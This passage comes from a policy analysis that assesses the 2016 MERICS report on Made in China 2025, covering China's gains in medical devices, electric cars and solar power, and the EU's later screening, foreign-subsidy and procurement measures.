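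The report predicted slow progress in software because of the cost of switching systems. Boullenois and colleagues judge that China only partly met its 2020 targets, which were 30 per cent of the market for simpler industrial software and 40 per cent for industrial cloud services. Chinese companies did best in cloud services, where strict rules kept foreign providers out. These services were also newer, so fewer customers had an old system to replace.

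### Market closure

The best evidence that China closed markets comes from medical devices. In 2021 the government issued a notice covering 315 types of medical and scientific equipment that Chinese factories could make, and it expected public hospitals to buy a rising share of this equipment made in China. This fits the pattern Wübbeke and colleagues described.

The notice reduced imports more than it hurt foreign companies. Imports of CT scanners fell by 45 per cent in two years. In 2022 foreign firms still had about 80 per cent of the Chinese market, though imports met only about 40 per cent of demand. The difference arose because the firms had moved production to China. Eight of the nine American makers of advanced medical devices that Boullenois and colleagues surveyed had expanded manufacturing there over the decade. The 2016 report predicted that the state would squeeze foreign suppliers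 out. In this industry the state often got them to build factories in China instead, which served the goal of replacing imports but left China dependent on foreign firms.

The timing was also less orderly than the three phases. Company managers told Boullenois and colleagues that 2015 was already a turning point for discrimination in many sectors. But in machine tools, foreign companies remained strong throughout. The Commission reports that Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens still controlled 69 per cent of the Chinese market for computer-controlled machines. China had aimed for a domestic share of 80 per cent.

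### Too cautious about breadth

The 2016 report underestimated how many industries China would become strong in. Electric cars are the clearest case. The report's examples of frontrunners include the carmaker SAIC and the steelmaker Baosteel but not BYD, and it describes Chinese carmakers' factories as very backward. According to the Commission, BYD sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.27 million in 2024. By then, Chinese companies had about 91 per cent of the Chinese market for such vehicles.

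Wübbeke and colleagues missed this partly because they looked for future winners among the companies with the most modern factories. BYD and its rivals gained more from having a new product, electric vehicles, and a market where foreign carmakers had less of a head start. The report had used the same sound reasoning to predict fast progress in 3D printing, a small industry, but did not apply it to electric vehicles, a very large one. Boullenois and colleagues found this pattern across the plan. Some of the largest Chinese gains were in young industries that lacked an established leader.

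The report also gave too much weight to waste, citing solar and wind power as warnings. Yet China's share of global solar manufacturing rose from 47 per cent in 2015 to at least 80 per cent at every stage of the supply chain, and by 2023 six of the ten largest makers of wind turbines were Chinese. The Commission credits both subsidies and Chinese companies' improvements in production. Boullenois and colleagues call the waste profound, but the surviving companies still became very competitive. Most Chinese makers of electric cars were likewise unprofitable even as exports rose sharply.

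MERICS had already changed its emphasis by 2019. In *Evolving Made in China 2025*, Zenglein and Holzmann found that Beijing had dropped the plan's name after foreign criticism but kept its aims, with 445 policy documents by the end of 2018. They described China as setting the pace in many emerging technologies. Seven of the ten largest makers of electric car batteries in 2017 were Chinese. They still considered dependence on foreign components a serious weakness, especially in chips, new materials and advanced machinery. They also gave private companies much more credit than the 2016 report had, writing that China's advances would have been impossible without them.

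It is harder to tell whether ordinary factories modernised. The Commission graded market shares, local production and new technologies, none of which shows what happened to a small garment maker. China now has 41 per cent of the world's installed industrial robots, but these could be concentrated in car and electronics plants. Boullenois and colleagues report that growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, stagnated over the decade. One would expect this if most latecomers stayed behind, but the measure covers the whole economy, including the declining property sector, so it is weak evidence about factories.

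### Did the plan cause the gains?

China was already strong in several of the plan's most successful industries when the State Council issued it. By 2015, Chinese companies held over 95 per cent of the domestic wind turbine market, and China was already the largest shipbuilder. Boullenois and colleagues think China had also basically reached its goals for high-speed rail by then. The plan can hardly have caused results that came before it, though earlier industrial policies may have contributed to them.

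Government grants were also not closely tied to the plan. Between 2015 and 2023, average grants to listed companies rose by 80 per cent, more slowly than GDP, and companies outside the targeted sectors benefited at least as much as those inside. Tax breaks for innovation grew much faster, by 28.8 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022, and Boullenois and colleagues consider them more closely tailored to the plan.

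They also cite a firm-level study that the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, published in 2024. It found that the plan had channelled subsidies into research and development at targeted companies, but without substantial gains in productivity or profit. This suggests that the plan didn't make companies more efficient, but they could still have gained a lot of market share, because a subsidised company can win customers by selling at a loss. And if companies outside the plan received similar support, comparing them with targeted companies would reveal little about the effect of Chinese subsidies in general.

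Electric cars offer the strongest evidence that policy made a difference. From 2015 to 2019, a car qualified for subsidies only if it had a Chinese-made battery. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis, paid for charging stations and took stakes in suppliers. These measures gave Chinese battery makers customers whom foreign rivals could not easily reach. But the government had promoted electric cars since 2007, so even here the credit belongs to an older policy that the 2015 plan continued and expanded. Industrial policy probably caused a good part of China's gains, and the 2015 plan itself a smaller part.

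### Germany's losses

By 2026 a similar dispute had developed over Germany's industrial weakness. Some attributed much of it to Chinese competition, while others mainly blamed high domestic costs and weak innovation.

The car industry supports the first view. Chinese brands took most of their home market for electric vehicles, which left German carmakers little room in the fastest-growing part of the Chinese market. The Chinese brands then began to win customers in Europe. But the same facts fit the second view. German companies lost ground in electric cars, where they had been slow, while Siemens kept a strong position in machine tools, where its technology remained ahead. In the EU Chamber's 2025 study, which Boullenois and colleagues cite, 33 per cent of foreign makers of advanced machinery and robots said they faced Chinese rivals with equal or better products at similar or lower prices,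 a serious challenge but one that most did not report.

The two explanations also overlap. Zenglein and Holzmann warned in 2019 that Chinese competition could cut European companies' profits and leave them less money for research. If that happened, Chinese competition caused some of Germany's weak innovation. High costs, in turn, worsen the effect of Chinese competition, since a company with expensive energy and labour loses more customers when a cheaper rival appears.

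Separating the causes would require comparing German industries that face similar costs but different amounts of Chinese competition. If German companies lost sales mainly where Chinese rivals gained them, Chinese competition would be the better explanation. If they also lost sales to American, Japanese and other European companies, the causes would be mostly domestic. The 2025 assessments evaluated China's performance rather than Germany's, so they show that Chinese pressure on German industry is real but not how much of the decline it caused.

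## How industry and governments responded

Wübbeke and colleagues wanted European governments to keep welcoming most Chinese investment, but thought they lacked adequate tools against state-led takeovers. They proposed five, which would apply equally to state-led investors from any country:

- Buyers that a state owned or financed would have to report their purchases and disclose who stood behind them.
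- Security screening would reach beyond the defence industry, because makers of machinery and business software now handled sensitive information too.
- The EU would apply its competition and state-aid rules to foreign investors.
- Governments would consider whether the buyer's country was equally open to European investors in the same industry.
- A new review would examine state-led purchases of high-tech companies. Officials could attach conditions or, in exceptional cases, block a deal.

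The fourth proposal, reciprocity, would have breached EU law, and Wübbeke and colleagues thought it would require changing the EU treaties. The high-tech review would need a major reform, which they called "currently politically highly unlikely". They also wanted Europe and the United States to ask China the purpose of its market-share targets and to track whether Chinese officials enforced them. If officials enforced the targets and talks failed, they wanted the EU to consider a case at the World Trade Organization.

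For a wider audience, Meissner and Wübbeke shortened the list. In The Diplomat's *China’s High-Tech Strategy Raises the Heat on Industrial Countries*, they asked mainly for screening that could uncover state involvement and for the use of EU competition rules against subsidised buyers. The EU has since adopted a version of both, and most of the other proposals have a counterpart as well:

| Proposal in 2016 | Closest measure since | Position in late 2026 |
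|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by state-backed buyers | Duties to report takeovers, in Germany from 2017 and under EU subsidy rules from 2023 | In force |
| Wider security screening | EU screening regulation, 2019 | Stricter version applies from January 2028 |
| State-aid rules for foreign investors | Foreign Subsidies Regulation, 2023 | In force, with simpler procedures planned |
| Reciprocity | International Procurement Instrument, 2022 | Covers public contracts, not takeovers |
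| Review of high-tech takeovers | Lists of sensitive technologies in screening law | Part of the stricter EU rules |
| WTO case over market-share targets | EU complaint about technology transfer, 2018 | Did not challenge the targets |

### Investment screening

Germany acted first. In July 2017 the government required buyers from outside the EU to report purchases of at least 25 per cent of a company that ran critical infrastructure or wrote software for it. It also gave the economics ministry four months instead of two to examine a deal. At the end of 2018 it lowered the threshold to 10 per cent in the most sensitive fields. In 2021 it extended the reporting requirement to cover companies working in chips, artificial intelligence, 3D printing and certain robots.

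These duties depend on what the target company does, while the disclosure rule that Wübbeke and colleagues proposed would have depended on who the buyer was. The German approach works better for a case like Kuka, whose buyer was mostly private.

The EU adopted its first regulation on screening foreign investment in March 2019. It let governments consider whether a deal involved named technologies, including robotics and semiconductors, and whether a foreign state controlled or funded the buyer. A good part of what Wübbeke and colleagues had called highly unlikely became law in little more than two years. But the legal test was still a risk to security or public order, so a government could not block a sale merely because it would move a valuable technology to China.

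The regulation also left large gaps. As Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) explains, it only encouraged countries to screen investments. Greece did not set up a system until May 2025, and Croatia and Cyprus still had none when negotiations on a revision began that June. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed another gap, for purchases by EU companies whose ultimate owners were outside the EU. Several of the Chinese deals in the MERICS report, including the bid for Aixtron, were structured this way.

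The revised regulation closes both gaps. According to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), every member state must screen investments, including those by EU-based companies under foreign control. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 January 2028. The compulsory minimum includes semiconductors, quantum technology, some AI models, military and dual-use goods, and critical raw materials. Opaque ownership counts as a risk factor, which is close to the MERICS concern about hidden state money.

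National governments still decide whether to allow foreign investments, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can only give opinions. The European Parliament wanted the Commission to decide cases that affect several countries, but member states kept that power. Wolters Kluwer's list of what countries must screen doesn't include ordinary industrial robots, so another takeover like Kuka's would still depend mostly on national law. Germany plans to combine its rules in a single Investment Screening Act.

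### Subsidised buyers and bidders

EU state-aid rules limit what European governments may give to companies, but they did not cover money from governments elsewhere. A Chinese company with cheap state loans could outbid a European rival barred from accepting the same help. Wübbeke and colleagues suggested extending the rules to all companies operating in the single market. They also wanted merger authorities to treat all state-owned companies from one country as a single company. Merger law applies only above certain sales thresholds, so combining these companies' sales would bring more deals under review.

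The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, follows the first suggestion fairly closely. Companies must report a takeover in advance if the target has sales of at least 500 million euros in the EU and the parties have received more than 50 million euros from foreign governments over three years. Bidders for very large public contracts have a similar duty. The European Commission can impose conditions or prohibit a deal, and can also open investigations on its own initiative.

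The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) reviews the law's first three years. By the end of May 2026, companies had reported 273 takeovers and mergers, three of which led to in-depth investigations. In those three cases, two of the buyers were from the United Arab Emirates and one, the online retailer JD.com, was from China. Another four in-depth investigations concerned public contracts, and the Commission opened two more on its own initiative, into the scanner maker Nuctech and the wind turbine maker Goldwind. Chinese companies featured in seven of the nine investigations, although the law applies to subsidies from any country outside the EU.

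The regulation has changed some outcomes. Chinese bidders withdrew from tenders for trains in Bulgaria and a solar park in Romania after investigations began. In Lisbon, a Portuguese-led consortium replaced a subsidiary of the Chinese train maker CRRC with the Polish company Pesa to save its bid for a metro line. The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026) reports that JD.com received conditional approval in November 2026 to buy the German electronics retailer Ceconomy.

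The European Commission calls the regulation "fit for purpose", but it is judging its own work, and some of its figures are less favourable. The share of large public tenders with at least one filing rose from 40 to 70 per cent in the first two years, then fell to 45 per cent in late 2025.

The reporting threshold is also too high to cover takeovers of many technology companies. Aixtron had worldwide sales of about 200 million euros in 2015, so a buyer would not have to report a similar deal today. The European Commission can demand a filing for smaller deals, but had not done so for any takeover by the time of its review. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU’s First FSR Review* (2026), the Commission plans to raise the merger thresholds, with adoption due in 2027. This would reduce paperwork, but leave more takeovers of small technology companies to national screening.

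### Reciprocity in public contracts

The EU never introduced the reciprocity test for takeovers, but it did introduce one for public contracts, which did not require treaty change. Under the International Procurement Instrument of 2022, the EU can restrict bidders from a country that shuts European companies out of its public contracts. The European Commission had first proposed such an instrument in 2012, four years before the MERICS report, and governments then argued about it for a decade.

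The instrument's first use concerned the Chinese market for medical devices. The European Commission found that 87 per cent of a sample of Chinese tenders excluded imported devices or discriminated against them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1197* (2025) connects this directly to Made in China 2025, citing targets for county hospitals to buy 70 per cent of their high-end devices from domestic producers by 2025 and 95 per cent by 2030. Wübbeke and colleagues had been unable to show that officials enforced the plan's market-share targets, but the European Commission found instructions to public buyers in this industry.

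The EU responded by excluding Chinese companies from public medical-device contracts worth 5 million euros or more, which make up about 59 per cent of the EU's public medical-device market. Other winning bidders may source no more than half of a contract's value from China. According to Sidley (2025), the measure runs until 29 June 2030, and the European Commission can lift it earlier if China opens its market or extend it for five years if China does not.

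China initially retaliated. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) records restrictions on European medical devices in Chinese government procurement from 6 July 2025. MERICS had presented reciprocity as a way to negotiate Chinese barriers down, but in this case it at first led to a new one.

In September 2026 the European Commission went further and proposed a preference for European suppliers in public contracts for strategic services. Euronews' *European Commission proposes EU preference in public procurement, excluding Chinese firms* (2026) describes China as the clear target, but Tao and Ma (2026), in *EU’s procurement act reportedly targets China*, note that the proposal names no country. The measure would let public buyers reject bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU. It still needs approval from the European Parliament and member states.

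The medical-device example also helps explain why the targets would have been hard to challenge at the WTO. The WTO's main rule against favouring domestic goods exempts government purchases, and China has not joined the separate agreement that opens them to foreign suppliers. The EU brought a WTO complaint against China in 2018, but it concerned rules that pressed foreign companies to hand over technology.

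### Business groups and companies

In March 2017, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China published *China Manufacturing 2025*, and the US Chamber of Commerce published a separate report. Both chambers warned, as MERICS had, that state support and discrimination would distort markets. The EU Chamber also gave an outlook for each industry, which MERICS had not done, and judged that China's new limits on investment abroad mattered little to the plan. But Chinese investment in Europe fell sharply after 2016, partly because of those limits, so European screening explains only part of the decline in takeovers.

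The agreement among the three studies is weaker confirmation than it looks. The chambers represent companies that had complained about Chinese policy for years, and MERICS had interviewed companies and business associations too. All three also worked from the same Chinese documents.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) was a less likely critic. It had long favoured closer trade, and its members included carmakers and machine builders that earned a great deal in China and had reason to fear retaliation. But in January 2019 it published a paper that called China both a partner and a "systemic competitor". The BDI made 54 demands, including stronger EU action against subsidised takeovers, and advised companies to examine the risks of depending on China.

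German companies had at first seen the plan mostly as an opportunity. Wessling and Bartsch (2026) recall in *Germany*, a study on the MERICS website, that many German actors welcomed it as a boost to cooperation and that companies doubted China could achieve much of it in ten years.

Many companies kept investing in China after the warnings. In 2018 the chemical company BASF announced a site in southern China that would cost up to 10 billion dollars, and in 2023 Volkswagen agreed to invest about 700 million dollars in the Chinese electric carmaker Xpeng. Wessling and Bartsch cite a survey by the German Chamber of Commerce in China in which 68 per cent of companies favoured joint research and development with China.

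Companies did not entirely ignore the MERICS advice. Wübbeke and colleagues had advised suppliers to limit technical cooperation to fields where Chinese partners were already advanced, so that both sides could learn. In 2016 these fields included 5G networks and 3D printing. By 2026 they also included electric cars and batteries, and 40 per cent of the companies in the survey reported that know-how flowed from China to Germany. The advice to reduce dependence on the Chinese market had less effect. A company that expects its toughest competitors to come from China has a good reason to stay there and learn from them, even if its government would prefer it to spread its risks.

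### Chinese objections

Chinese officials maintained that the plan treated foreign and domestic companies alike, and Chinese commentators have long objected that Western analysts treat China's development as a threat. The later European laws drew similar complaints. In Tao and Ma's article for the state-run *Global Times*, Jian Junbo, a scholar at Fudan University, calls the procurement proposal protectionist and discriminatory. In *EU's approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works*, Liu (2026) cites analysts who regard security as a pretext for protectionism.

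The objection is partly unfair to the MERICS report, which said the world had good reasons to welcome Chinese innovation if China competed fairly. But the exposure chart supports the objection, because a country appears just as vulnerable whether its Chinese rivals win through subsidies or through better products. Wübbeke and colleagues also recommended a European industrial policy, with public investment, public purchases and takeover protection for cyber-defence companies. They wanted it to be narrow, unlike the Chinese plan, but the methods were similar.

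China imposed sanctions on MERICS on 22 March 2021, but the timing suggests that it was responding to EU sanctions rather than to the 2016 report. Earlier that day, the EU had sanctioned four Chinese officials and a security agency over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. China then sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, including MERICS and the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee. The Chinese foreign ministry accused them of harming China's sovereignty and spreading lies, but it did not name the 2016 report or any other MERICS publication.

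### Did the report harden European policy?

The US Trade Representative cited the report in the March 2018 investigation that led to President Trump's first tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials found the report useful, but they may have used it to support a case they already wanted to make. Later EU laws, especially on foreign subsidies, closely resemble the report's recommendations. Other groups, including the BDI, asked for similar laws, so the resemblance does not show whose advice the EU followed.

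The order of events suggests that the change began before the MERICS report was published. Midea's bid for Kuka alarmed German politicians in spring 2016, and in June the EU's new China strategy called for reciprocity and fair competition. In October the German economics ministry withdrew its approval of the Aixtron sale, and its minister, Sigmar Gabriel, called for stronger protection against state-backed buyers. President Obama blocked the sale of Aixtron's American business on 2 December. The MERICS report lists a Chinese document dated 8 December, so the report came out after these events. When Germany, France and Italy asked the European Commission for stronger screening powers in February 2017, they were continuing a campaign that the German government had begun.

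The Chinese plan itself could also worry readers who had not seen the MERICS report. Bonnie Glaser, an American China specialist, told Canadian members of parliament that many people were surprised by how public and detailed the plan was, and that the Germans in particular were very worried (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). American pressure on allies then grew under Trump, and businesses continued to complain throughout.

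In March 2019 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief described China as a partner, an economic competitor and "a systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance". The BDI had used a similar phrase, "systemic competitor", two months earlier, but it was referring to economic systems and the EU document to political ones. The MERICS argument corresponds to the document's description of China as an economic competitor seeking technological leadership. The document also cites Made in China 2025 as an example of state-driven policy and includes a commitment to look for gaps in EU law on foreign state ownership and financing, which led to the Foreign Subsidies Regulation.

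This makes it unlikely that the report caused the change in European policy. More likely, it helped people who already wanted the change by giving them figures, traced ownership chains and a chart that was easy to reproduce. Stronger evidence that it caused the change would be testimony from officials that the report changed their position, or early legislative drafts that used its ideas.

### The US Chamber's verdict in 2026

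The preface to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (May 2026) concludes that the warnings in the studies of 2016 and 2017 were "if anything, measured". It says governments had the information but too often did too little with it, and it links the delay to lost competitiveness and industrial capacity.

The Chamber has an interest in this conclusion. It wrote one of the early warnings, its members compete with Chinese companies, and the preface introduces a new report meant to prompt action. It also claims some credit for the MERICS study, which it says was among those based on the Chamber's translation of the Technology Roadmap. Wübbeke and colleagues cite the Chinese original, on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They may also have seen the translation, but their endnote contains no evidence that they depended on it. The Chamber attributes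 to MERICS a sentence that does not appear in the main text of the report, so its account warrants some caution.

Its verdict on the forecasts is still fair, since Wübbeke and colleagues underestimated how many industries China would become strong in. The complaint about governments is harder to assess. Europe did respond, but slowly. Compulsory screening will not apply across the EU until more than eleven years after the MERICS report.

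Faster screening would have protected some technology companies from takeovers, but it could not have stopped BYD from building better and cheaper electric cars in China. The EU responded to this competition in October 2024 with extra tariffs on Chinese-made electric cars, a measure not among the MERICS recommendations. The Chamber's preface gives no estimate of how much industry an earlier response would have saved.
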